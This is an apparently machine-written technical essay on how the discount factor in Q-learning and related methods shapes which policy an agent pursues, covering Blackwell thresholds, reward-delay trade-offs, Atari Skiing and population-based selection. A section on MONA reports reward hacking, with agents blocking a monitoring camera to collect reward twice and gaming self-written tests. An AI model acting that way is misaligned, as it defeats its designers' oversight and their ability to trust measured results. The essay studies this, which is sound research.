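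An algorithm that maximized the weighted average directly would find the policy with the highest average reward at any γ. Q-learning doesn't do this, so γ affects which policy it finds.

Naik and colleagues also point out a problem for networks that can't represent every policy. A policy that is optimal for the discounted sum must do at least as well as every other policy from every state. A table can always represent such a policy, but among the policies a given network can represent, one may be better from some states and another from others. No policy is then best unless the designer decides how much each state counts. The average reward is a single number for each policy, so the policies can always be ranked by it.

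### The threshold in Blackwell's theorem

In the two loops, every γ between 0.841 and 1 leads to the highest average reward. Blackwell proved in 1962 that in any task with finitely many states and actions, at least one policy stays optimal for all γ close enough to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell-optimal, and it also maximizes the average reward.

Maximising the discounted sum with γ close enough to 1 is a stricter standard than maximising the average reward, which is unaffected by anything the agent gains in a limited time. If two policies earn the same per step in the long run but one of them collects 100 extra points at the start, their average rewards are equal. With γ close enough to 1, the discounted sum is still higher for the policy that collects the extra points.

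A Markov decision process (MDP) is a task described by states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) define the Blackwell discount factor as the threshold above which every policy that is optimal for the discounted sum is also Blackwell-optimal. They show that this threshold always exists and is below 1.

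For a fixed policy, the Bellman equations are linear, with one equation per state, so each state's value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, like the values of the two loops. The difference between two policies' values at a state is also such a ratio, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many. Because there are finitely many states and deterministic policies, the ranking of policies can change at only finitely many values of γ below 1. Above the largest of these, the ranking at each state stays the same.

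Grand-Clément and Petrik warn against a common confusion about this threshold. In one of their examples, the agent chooses between three actions:

| Action | Discounted value | Undiscounted score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 6γ − 8γ² | −2 |
| Third | (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ² | 0.89 |

The first action is Blackwell-optimal, and it is optimal for every γ from 0.5 upwards. But at γ = 0.75 the third action is also worth exactly 1, so an agent could choose it and score only 0.89. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 0.75 rather than 0.5.

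### How close to 1 is close enough?

The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive an upper limit for it from polynomials whose roots include the discount factors at which two policies tie. They show that γ = 1 is also a root, so the other roots can't be arbitrarily close to 1, because a known result gives a minimum distance between different roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients.

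Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, improve this limit by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. Suppose a task has n states, whole-number rewards between −W and W, and transition probabilities that are all multiples of 1/M. Then any horizon longer than

1 + 4W · M^(n−1) · B

steps is enough, where B is the largest binomial coefficient for n + 1, the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 things (rounded down).

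The two-loop task has 9 states and no randomness, so n = 9, W = 2 and M = 1. Its actual threshold of 0.841 corresponds to a horizon of 6.3 steps. The 2026 formula gives a horizon of 2,017 steps, and the 2023 formula gives more than 10¹³¹. Both are far longer than this task needs, but a computer could use the 2026 horizon.

Randomness can push the true threshold very close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues construct a task in which the best long-run policy depends on a very unlikely success. They state the task in terms of costs. In terms of rewards, an agent can wait and earn nothing, or lose 1 point to make an attempt. With M = 10 and n = 10, an attempt succeeds only if nine events occur in a row, each with a 1 in 10 chance. If one doesn't occur, the agent returns to the start. After a success, it earns 1 point on every step forever.

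An agent that keeps trying will eventually succeed, so its average reward is 1, compared with 0 for waiting. But each attempt loses 1 point now and has a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize worth roughly as many points as the horizon has steps. Waiting therefore maximizes the discounted sum unless the horizon is longer than about a billion steps, which is about two years of play at DQN's rate of 15 decisions per second.

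Tasks without randomness are easier if only the average reward matters. Allamigeon and colleagues cite a 1996 result that a horizon of 8Wn³ steps is then enough for the best discounted policy to also earn the highest average reward, where n is the number of states and W is the maximum reward size. For 100 states and rewards of up to 2 points, this comes to 16 million steps.

To use any of these formulas, a designer needs to know the number of states and the size of the rewards. If the task is random, the designer also needs the exact form of the transition probabilities. An agent that learns from experience usually starts without this information. Naik and colleagues add that the actual threshold depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which is also unknown beforehand. Choosing a γ extremely close to 1 to be safe brings back the slow and unstable training that discounting is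 meant to prevent.

### A higher γ can give a lower score

Raising γ does not always improve the score, which makes the threshold harder to search for. Samiei and colleagues give a simple example. At a fork, the left branch gives 10 points immediately. The right branch gives nothing on the first step, 50 points on the second and −50 on the third, so its discounted value is 50γ − 50γ².

| γ | Value of left | Value of right | Greedy choice | Undiscounted score |
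|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.5 | Left | 10 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 10.5 | Right | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | Right | 0 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 10.5 | Right | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | Left | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | Left | 10 |

Setting the two values equal gives γ² − γ + 0.2 = 0, so the agent's choice changes at γ = 0.276 and again at γ = 0.724. With a very low γ, the agent gives little weight to either delayed reward. With an intermediate γ, the 50 points carry enough weight to be attractive, and the loss one step later carries noticeably less. The two nearly cancel only when γ is high. An agent with γ = 0.1 therefore scores 10 points more than one with γ = 0.5.

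In a second fork, the left branch again gives 10 points at once, but the right branch leads to a delayed jackpot of 200 points. The values that Samiei and colleagues list for the jackpot match 200γ⁴, so the best choice changes only once, from left to right at γ = 0.47. Raising γ in this fork therefore never lowers the undiscounted score.

Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the better of two policies can change any number of times as γ rises, at any discount factors we choose. In their construction, one action gives 1 point at once and the other leads to a series of rewards. The value of the series is a polynomial in γ, and we can pick the rewards so that it crosses 1 at each of those discount factors.

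For instance, suppose an agent can take either a single point now or a series of −930, 1,930 and −1,000 points. The single point has the higher undiscounted score, because the series totals 0. But the discounted value of the series is above 1 when γ is between 0.95 and 0.98. An agent with γ = 0.9 or γ = 0.99 takes the single point, while an agent with γ = 0.97 values the series at 1.2 and chooses it. A designer who tested only 0.9 and 0.99 could wrongly assume that every value in between also leads to the right choice.

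In versions of Samiei and colleagues' foraging task with the 40 rewards in two clusters, the best γ also depended on how spread out the rewards were. The standard deviation of the reward positions ranged from 1 to 10 squares. The best γ was 0.938, a horizon of 16 steps, for the five most compact layouts and 0.969, or 32 steps, for the five most spread out. Having fewer rewards in each cluster also favoured a higher γ. These results come from trained agents, so they combine the metric gap with the effect of γ on learning.

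### Speed against reliability

Many tasks end as soon as the agent succeeds, and the only reward is 1 point for success. The undiscounted score of a policy is then its probability of success. Discounting also rewards speed, so the agent may accept a lower chance of success in order to finish sooner.

Suppose one plan has a 60 per cent chance of success on step 20, and another has a 90 per cent chance on step 100.

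| γ | Value of 60 per cent on step 20 | Value of 90 per cent on step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.496 | 0.333 |
| 0.995 | 0.545 | 0.548 |
| 0.999 | 0.589 | 0.815 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.900 |

At γ = 0.99, the agent chooses the fast plan and fails four times as often as it would with the slow one. We can also read this choice as a response to an imagined 1 per cent risk of the game ending on each step. The slow plan takes 80 more steps, which the agent would have only a 45 per cent chance of surviving. Even a plan that was certain to succeed on step 100 would be worth only 0.37, so no increase in reliability could make up for the delay. The agent prefers the slow plan once γ exceeds 0.9949, a horizon of about 198 steps.

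Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the two goals combine when γ is close to 1. Let p be a policy's probability of success and L the average number of steps it takes when it succeeds. If every episode ends within H steps, its discounted value is

p · (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)) + error

where the error is at most (H − 1)(H − 2)(1 − γ)²/2. As γ approaches 1, the difference in success probability outweighs everything else. If two policies have the same p, the one with the smaller L has the higher value. Ayoub and colleagues prove that every Blackwell-optimal policy maximizes the chance of success and, among the policies that do so, takes the fewest steps on average when it succeeds.

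The approximation requires a γ much closer to 1 than the usual settings. With H = 100, the error can be as large as 0.49 at γ = 0.99, which is too large for the formula to be useful. At γ = 0.9999, the error is at most 0.00005.

Slight discounting can be better than none if the designer also cares about speed. One of Ayoub and colleagues' examples has three policies. Two always succeed but take different amounts of time, and the third is faster but sometimes fails. For example, the reliable policies could take 3.2 and 3.8 steps on average, and the third could take 2 steps and succeed 90 per cent of the time.

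At γ = 1, the two reliable policies tie, so the agent may choose the slower one. For any γ between 0.916 and 1, the 3.2-step policy is the only optimum. Below 0.916, the agent prefers the policy that fails 10 per cent of the time.

Ayoub and colleagues applied this to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer a question, discounting the reward for a correct answer according to the length of the reasoning. On several sets of mathematics problems, the models gave much shorter answers and were as accurate as models trained without discounting. However, the discounted models made more attempts at each problem during training, to keep the total text comparable. The training method also learns a policy directly instead of Q-values, so the result is evidence about the discounted objective and not about Q-networks.

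### Episodes of fixed length

The conflict between speed and reliability disappears when every episode has the same length and the reward comes at the end. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove this for agents with goals such as reaching a target without a collision. If the reward of 1 always comes at time H, the discounted value of a policy is

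γ^H · p

If the reward for success arrives at the same step under every policy, discounting multiplies every policy's success probability by the same number, so the best policy is the same for every γ above 0. If both plans in the 60-or-90 per cent example received their reward after 100 steps, they would be worth 0.22 and 0.33 at γ = 0.99, and the agent would choose the 90 per cent plan.

A designer could therefore keep an episode running after the agent succeeds and give the reward at a fixed time. The agent's state would have to include whether it had already succeeded. However, the values become very small in long episodes. With H = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, even a guaranteed success has a value of only 0.00004 at the start, which makes it hard for a network to learn differences between actions.

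If the episode can end early, at time T, the discounted value is the average over all episodes of γ^T for a success and 0 for a failure. Adalat and colleagues show that this value lies between γ^H · p and p, where p is the chance of success and H is the maximum episode length. This also limits the metric gap, because the discounted optimum must have a value at least as high as that of the most reliable policy. Its chance of success is therefore at least γ^H times the highest possible chance.

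For H = 100 and γ = 0.99, this guarantees only 37 per cent of the best possible success rate. To keep the loss within a chosen limit ξ, it is enough to set

γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H)

To keep the loss to at most 5 percentage points in a 100-step task, γ must be at least 0.9995, which gives a horizon of about 1,950 steps. Unlike the formulas for the Blackwell threshold, this bound requires only the maximum episode length. It limits the loss but doesn't guarantee that the agent finds the most reliable policy.

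### A goal the agent never reaches

In tasks with costs, the best policy for the discounted sum can fail to reach a goal that is only a few steps away. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, use a line of six states, numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at 5. The agent can move one state up or down, and moving down from state 0 leaves it there. A step from state x costs x + 1, so going from state 0 straight to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. There are no further costs after the agent reaches the goal.

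Staying in state 0 costs 1 point per step forever, so its undiscounted cost is infinite. Its discounted cost, however, is 1/(1 − γ), compared with

1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴

for going to the goal. At γ = 0.9, staying costs 10 and going costs 11.4, so the optimal plan is never to leave. The agent stays put even though its horizon of 10 steps is twice the distance to the goal. It would leave only with a γ above about 0.916. At γ = 0.99, the costs are 100 and 14.6, and the choice is clear.

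The agent stays forever rather than planning to make the trip later, because each time it compares the two options, it is in the same state with the same penalties. This happens because the penalties rise on the way to the goal, and discounting makes an endless series of small penalties add up to less than a short series of larger ones. If every step had a penalty of 1 point, the discounted penalty for reaching the goal in n steps would be (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which is always less than the 1/(1 − γ) for never reaching it.

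Georgiev and colleagues prove that in any such planning problem where the agent can reach the goal but can also go round in a cycle, there are positive step costs and a γ for which the discounted optimal policy never reaches the goal. They recommend ending the task at the goal and minimizing the undiscounted total cost.

Switching to the average score per step doesn't automatically solve the problem. Suppose the task repeats forever, and the agent returns from the goal to state 0 in one step without losing points. Each round trip loses 15 points over six steps, or 2.5 per step, while staying in state 0 loses only 1 per step. The agent makes the trip only if the designer adds a bonus of more than 9 points for reaching the goal.

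## Does an agent that acts on discounted Q-values pursue its designer's undiscounted goal?

Researchers give four kinds of answer. Van Seijen and colleagues treat γ as a tuning parameter, so the goal is still the undiscounted score. Naik and colleagues argue that γ changes the problem a greedy agent solves. Several papers in decision theory treat discounting as part of the goal. A fourth view is that a Q-network only predicts, and "pursuing" describes the rule that turns its predictions into actions.

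These answers conflict less than they seem to, because some are about the designer and others are about the agent. A designer can pursue a high undiscounted score by training agents on discounted rewards and keeping the one that scores best. That agent will still give up points when doing so increases its discounted sum of rewards.

### A ski run that depends on the horizon

The best value of γ varies between Atari games, as it should if γ is a tuning parameter. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) used SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that bootstraps from the action the agent actually takes next. The best γ differed substantially between *Seaquest* and *Asterix*, and values from 0.5 to 0.9 or above 0.9999 did badly. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020), the agent for *Ms. Pac-Man* scored 18 per cent more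 with γ = 0.9 than with 0.99.

*Skiing* is the clearest example of how a short horizon can affect an agent's behavior. The player loses points for every moment on the slope, and the game adds a five-second penalty for each missed gate, but only at the finish. According to *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021), a near-optimal run takes about 500 decisions, and an agent with a low γ tends to slow down because that postpones the penalty.

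At 15 decisions per second, the five-second penalty for a missed gate equals 75 steps of waiting. If the agent has missed m gates and is about to finish, finishing brings a penalty of 75m. Never finishing brings a discounted penalty of 1/(1−γ), which is the horizon. Stalling therefore has the smaller discounted penalty whenever 75m is larger than the horizon. At γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps, so two missed gates are enough.

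From the top of the slope, in units of one step's waiting, the values are:

| γ | Perfect run of 500 steps | Run of 500 steps that misses 10 gates | Never finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −99.3 | −104.3 | −100 |
| 0.998 | −316 | −592 | −500 |
| 0.9998 | −476 | −1,155 | −5,000 |
| 1 | −500 | −1,250 | no limit |

The perfect run is the best of the three at every γ, so an agent that could already ski perfectly would have no reason to stall. But at γ = 0.99 and 0.998, a beginner that misses ten gates does better by stalling than by finishing. Finishing is better only at the longer horizons, and the beginner has to finish to learn what the gates are worth.

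The 2021 paper set γ to about 0.9998 for this game. Its agent, C-DQN, uses a modified loss function that makes training more stable:

| Player | *Skiing* | *Private Eye* |
|---|---|---|
| Human | −4,337 | 69,571 |
| Rainbow | −12,958 | 4,234 |
| DQN, same settings as C-DQN | −29,751 | 7,948 |
| C-DQN | −3,697 | 14,730 |
| Agent57 | −4,203 | 79,716 |

DQN had the same γ as C-DQN and did worse than random play, which scores about −17,098. The score appears to count hundredths of a second, since 500 decisions last 33 seconds and the best possible score is −3,272. DQN's result would then be almost five minutes on the slope, so it probably learned to stall despite the long horizon. A suitable γ was not enough without stable training. (Rainbow's result says little about γ, because it clips rewards, which makes *Skiing* unlearnable.)

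In a cleaner comparison, *Agent57* (2020) raised R2D2's γ from its usual 0.997 to 0.9999, and R2D2 then beat the human score on *Skiing*. According to *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021), Agent57 was the first deep agent known to reach human level on this game. Using 0.9999 for every game made R2D2 very unstable and lowered its overall performance.

*Private Eye* is weaker evidence. Its rewards are far apart, but they are also hard to find, and Agent57 differs from the other agents in how it explores as well as in its horizon.

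*Skiing* supports the tuning view, since the designer wanted the same thing at every γ and only needed one that worked. It also supports Naik and colleagues, because changing γ changed which of the beginner's available policies was best.

### How the score reaches the agent

The score can shape an agent through the learning update or through selection. The update adds each reward to a discounted estimate of the rewards that follow, and never uses the undiscounted total. In selection, the designer, or a program acting for the designer, compares final scores and keeps the γ that produced the best one.

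*Agent57* chooses automatically among 32 settings, whose discount factors range from 0.99 to 0.9999. To isolate the benefit of this selection, the paper added the same kind of selection to a version of R2D2 without exploration bonuses. The number of games in which the agent scored above human level rose from 52 to 54 out of 57. On ten especially hard games, the average score, capped at human level, rose by close to 20 per cent. The full Agent57 soon settled on a high γ in *Skiing* and generally kept a low one in *Hero*. In *Gravitar* and *Beam Rider*, it started with low values and moved to higher ones.

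Selection gives only coarse control over what an agent learns, because a choice among 32 settings carries at most five bits of information, while the update adjusts a whole network from millions of experiences. Selection is also limited to the policies that discounted training produces. In van Seijen and colleagues' windy grid, even trying every γ would not produce the best possible score.

But designers often select more than γ. In the C-DQN experiments, the network's parameters were saved every 10,000 steps, and the three versions with the best scores during training were picked. One of the three was then chosen using a further 400 games, and another 400 gave the reported result. This procedure selects parameters directly by undiscounted score, so it could favour a network that happened to behave more patiently than its γ implied.

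### Short-sighted learners that serve later rewards

Selection of this kind can override the horizon in the update. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a small test in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The agent can't see that move, and its rewards are:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
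|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now than cooperating, but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. With γ = 0, only the current reward counts, so the agent should defect.

Agents trained with a simple policy-gradient method and γ = 0 defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often cooperated, although every update still used γ = 0. Learners that had been cooperating had higher rewards when the program compared them, so it copied their parameters.

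Even without outer selection, Q-learning with γ = 0 failed the test in three of five runs, where the agent kept cooperating on about 80 to 90 per cent of steps. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between successive actions.

Suppose the agent acts at random on 10 per cent of steps, so it takes its currently preferred action 95 per cent of the time. While it mostly cooperates, the estimate for cooperating moves towards −0.05. Its rare defections usually follow cooperation, so they slowly push the estimate for defecting up towards 0.45. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent defects on nearly every step. Most defections now follow other defections, so the estimate for defecting quickly drops towards −0.45, and the agent goes back to cooperating. Because the estimate for defecting rises slowly and falls quickly, the agent spends most of its time cooperating.

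This happens because the agent can't observe its previous action. If it could, it would learn separate Q-values for each previous action, and defecting would have the higher value in both cases. A deep Q-network that receives only four recent screens may also miss parts of the state, so a low γ doesn't guarantee that its estimates ignore the later effects of its behaviour.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners among copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This largely restored defection in the small tests but did not work well in a simulation of news recommendation, where population-based training had made the recommender more accurate but had also made users' interests change faster.

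These learners were tiny, and the policy-gradient agent had a single parameter, so selection could easily find the patient version. Picking one of a few saved Atari networks applies much weaker selection pressure. Still, the results show that the γ in the update may not describe everything that training favours.

### Is there a best policy to pursue?

Naik and colleagues' stronger claim is that, in tasks that never end, discounted control with function approximation (a network or another compact formula instead of a table) has no well-defined best policy. This is because, as explained earlier, each policy a network can represent may be better than another from some states and worse from others.

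Suppose a task alternates forever between two states, X and Y, and the network has to take the same action in both because it can't tell them apart. Going left earns 2 points in X and nothing in Y. Going right earns nothing in X and 3 points in Y. At γ = 0.5, the two policies compare as follows:

| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted value from X | 2.67 | 2.00 |
| Discounted value from Y | 1.33 | 4.00 |
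| Average reward per step | 1.0 | 1.5 |

By discounted value, going left is better from X and going right is better from Y, so neither is best from both states. Going right has the higher average reward. Raising γ above 2/3 also resolves this case by making going right better from both states, but in general the designer doesn't know how high γ has to be.

One response is to give each state a weight and maximise the weighted average of the discounted values. Naik and colleagues consider several choices of weights. Weighting by the starting states favours the beginning of a task that never ends, though the agent may never see those states again. Weighting each state by how often the policy visits it is equivalent to maximising average reward, whatever γ is. Any other fixed weights are extra information that the designer has to supply and justify.

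A deep Q-network does produce a definite choice in this example, because its training data determines how heavily X and Y are weighted. If its memory contains X and Y equally often and both actions in equal numbers, the estimates are 1 + γM for left and 1.5 + γM for right, where M is the larger of the two, so the network chooses right at every γ. But nobody chose those weights, and in a larger task they would shift as the agent's behaviour changed the contents of its memory. The training procedure can therefore give a definite result even where the discounted objective doesn't define one, which is close to Naik and colleagues' objection.

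*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) accepts their argument and adds that discounted solutions depend on where the agent starts. But *Policy Gradient for Continuing Tasks in Non-stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) points out that when two policies end up in the same good state and earn the same long-run average, the discounted return is higher for the one that gets there sooner. A designer who cares about that delay loses information by switching to the average.

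The argument is weaker for Atari because, as Naik and colleagues accept, a game with an end has a natural objective, the sum of its rewards, which can rank any two policies from the start of play. They add that tasks with extremely long episodes are "episodic in name only". Their narrower claim, that a greedy agent's γ can change which policy it prefers (as in the example of the two loops), holds even for a short game.

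### Discounting as part of the goal

Some designers do want rewards sooner. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, separates the environment from the task that a designer sets in it. The task consists of the rewards, the allowed policies, a discount for each transition, and an "interest" weight for each state. A discount of 0 on the last transition can mark the end of an episode by cutting off all later rewards. The interest weights supply the information that Naik and colleagues say is missing when a network can't be optimal in every state.

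In White's example, a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. It loses a point for every step and more for turning, especially with the passenger on board. With a discount of 0.1 on the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, the taxi approached the passenger from a direction that kept penalties low on the rest of the trip, and its total was −7.7. When the pickup discount was 0, it didn't take the rest of the trip into account, and its total was −8. When the discount of 0 applied to a state instead of the pickup transition, the taxi picked up the passenger but kept returning to the same square and never delivered them.

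White compares the first two trips by their undiscounted totals. So in this example the discounts, which are part of the specified task, also serve as parameters to tune for an undiscounted result.

In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) asks which discounts a rational designer could want. In one example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, where it can jump down but not climb back up. The utilities assigned to the possible routes don't look irrational, yet a model with one state per path and a fixed γ can't reproduce them. At γ = 0.9, matching the utilities of five routes forces the other two to −30 and −20. Both values are wrong, and they rank the two routes in the wrong order, as does every other γ below 1.

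Pitis starts from seven axioms about rational preference and derives a discount factor that can vary with the state and action. The factor can exceed 1 for a while, as long as rewards are discounted in the long run. There is always a model with a fixed γ that gives the optimal policy its correct value, but that model may give other policies the wrong values. These errors don't harm an agent that can act optimally, but they matter for a network that has to choose among imperfect policies.

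Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show how preferences can determine the discount. They add one axiom to the standard ones for rational choice under uncertainty. It requires that putting the same experience t in front of two futures shrinks the difference in their value by a factor γ(t), whichever futures they are. If a future A is worth 10 more than B now, and the difference is 9 when t comes first, then γ(t) = 0.9. Preferences satisfy all the axioms exactly when some reward and discount function satisfy

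u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where u is the utility of a sequence of experiences and h is whatever follows t. The plain sum, with γ(t) = 1 throughout, needs a stronger condition called additivity. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) likewise concludes that adding up rewards is enough only for additive preferences, and that other rational preferences also need a multiplier on future reward.

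Bowling and colleagues treat the designer's preferences as a separate case, in which the designer works out the discounts and gives the agent rewards that already include them. The agent then just adds the rewards up. This matters when inferring a goal from a trained agent. If an Atari designer values every point equally, the designer's discount is 1 until the game ends. A training discount of 0.99 then shapes the agent's choices but is not part of the designer's goal. The decision-theoretic papers are consistent with the tuning view in this case and differ from it only when the designer would accept a smaller reward to get it sooner.

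### Shortening the horizon on purpose

A designer may also want a short-sighted agent because the reward is flawed. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer would not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies multi-step cases, where an early action makes a later reward easier to get without doing the job properly.

MONA trains the agent to maximise only the immediate reward, which is equivalent to setting γ = 0. To keep the agent useful over longer tasks, an overseer gives each action an approval reward based on how much it seems likely to help later. The agent can then learn to prepare for the future in ways the overseer understands, but later rewards don't reinforce its earlier actions.

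"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary training in two language-model tasks and one small grid task. In the grid task, the agent is meant to push one block into a hole while a camera watches, but it can get the reward twice by blocking the camera. Agents with longer optimisation horizons were more likely to do this, while an agent with a one-step horizon and accurate approval did the task as intended. When approval was noisy, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but there was still an intermediate range of horizons at which it did not tamper with the camera.

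In a programming task where the agent wrote both the tests and the code, an agent trained the ordinary way earned more of the measured reward than one trained with MONA, but the MONA agent's programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. The agent that came closer to maximising the undiscounted reward therefore did less of what the designer wanted.

This protection also keeps an agent trained with MONA from discovering a good strategy if the overseer can't see its merit in advance. The agent can still exploit flaws in a single step. When the researchers based approval on simulated outcomes instead of the overseer's judgement, multi-step hacking returned. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of 2025.

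### Prediction and the action rule

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* argues that rewards change a network's parameters during training, but that this alone doesn't make the trained network seek reward. The essay is mainly about policy-gradient methods, where the policy itself need not predict reward. A Q-network's outputs, however, are predictions of discounted reward, and the greedy rule picks the action with the largest one. If these predictions rank the actions correctly, the agent does what a maximiser of discounted reward would do.

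Part of Turner's point still applies. A trained DQN takes screens as input, not rewards. If a designer switched off the reward signal and left the screens unchanged, the agent would play exactly as before, because it acts on what it learned to predict during training.

Whether an agent pursues the undiscounted goal also depends on its action rule. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) gives an example with γ = 1 that has the same tie as the corridor. Leaving a state for 1 point and staying in it have equal optimal Q-values, so a greedy agent may stay forever and score nothing, even though its predictions of the undiscounted score are perfect. In a network with several value heads, changing which head the rule uses can also change the agent's behaviour without changing any prediction.

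A Q-network only makes predictions, but the agent consists of the network and the rule that chooses actions. The agent can consistently accept fewer points to get them sooner, in a way that depends on γ.

### Training methods that mix or drop the discount

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, often using a critic, a network that estimates values. The exact gradient of the discounted return uses discounted Q-values and also multiplies the adjustment at step t by γ^t. Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors*, note that most practical implementations leave out γ^t. In a typical MuJoCo task, where γ is 0.99 and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, this gives a decision at step 500 the same weight as the first one, instead of 0.007 times as much.

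The usual update therefore has a horizon of about 100 steps from each state but weights states equally throughout the episode. It is not the exact gradient of either the discounted return or the score. DQN does something similar when it draws experiences from memory without favouring the start of a game. It learns from the whole game, though each estimate still discounts future rewards.

Tang and colleagues say that raising γ to 0.999 to match the episode length rarely works well. They instead estimate long-horizon values by adding corrections to short-horizon ones. The first correction treats the short-horizon value as a reward and adds it up along the trajectory, and later corrections repeat this step. For a constant reward of 1 per step, the value is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. One correction raises the estimate from 100 to 190, and it takes 28 corrections to reach 95 per cent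 of 1,000. Noise in the estimates also adds up, so the best number of corrections may be small.

Language-model training often drops the discount. Lee and Ryu describe a large body of work that uses γ = 1 and gives one reward at the end of the model's text. The training objective is then the undiscounted reward itself, so the mismatch that γ causes disappears. That reward may still fail to capture what the designer wants, as MONA's examples show. Lee and Ryu prove that certain policy-gradient methods converge in the undiscounted setting if every action keeps a nonzero probability. This condition prevents an agent from staying in one place forever by always choosing the same action.

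### A test with movable rewards

An experiment could measure what a trained agent trades off. Let it choose at a fork between 1 point after 10 steps and 2 points after a longer delay, then lengthen that delay until it switches to the smaller reward. The delay at which it is indifferent shows how it weighs time against points:

| Agent | Indifferent when the 2 points come after |
|---|---|
| Exact Q-values, γ = 0.9 | 17 steps |
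| Exact Q-values, γ = 0.99 | 79 steps |
| Exact Q-values, γ = 0.999 | 703 steps |
| Maximises the score | no delay that fits in the episode |

If both rewards were 100 steps further away, an agent with a single γ of 0.99 would still accept 69 extra steps for the second point. An agent with hyperbolic weights and k = 0.01 would accept 210 extra steps, up from 110.

The screen has to show the delays, for example as the lengths of two corridors, because a frozen network can't respond to a delay that isn't in its input. The network also has to be trained on long corridors, or a strange choice might only mean that its estimates are poor in unfamiliar states. One solution is to train it on single corridors of every length, but on forks between two corridors only when the delays are short enough that every γ under test favours the larger reward. Forks with long delays then test how the network combines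 values it has already learned.

If agents trained with different γs switched at the delays in the table, that would support Naik and colleagues' claim that γ changes the problem a greedy agent solves. If they all kept choosing the larger reward, they would have learned something closer to a rule of taking the larger reward. To measure the effect of selection, the designer could repeat the test on networks chosen by their undiscounted scores and see whether they wait longer than their γ implies.

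The result wouldn't show whether discounting is part of the designer's goal. To find out, we would have to ask the designer whether they would also choose the smaller, earlier reward. If they would, they discount later rewards too. If they call that choice a mistake, their goal is the undiscounted score.

Schultheis and colleagues came close to this kind of measurement when they estimated a simulated agent's discount curve from when it switched actions. Krueger and colleagues' test also detects concern for later reward, but with a fixed delay of one step. An existing game, *Skiing*, allows a version of the measurement. By the calculation above, an agent with exact values should start to stall after two missed gates at γ = 0.99 and after seven at γ = 0.998.
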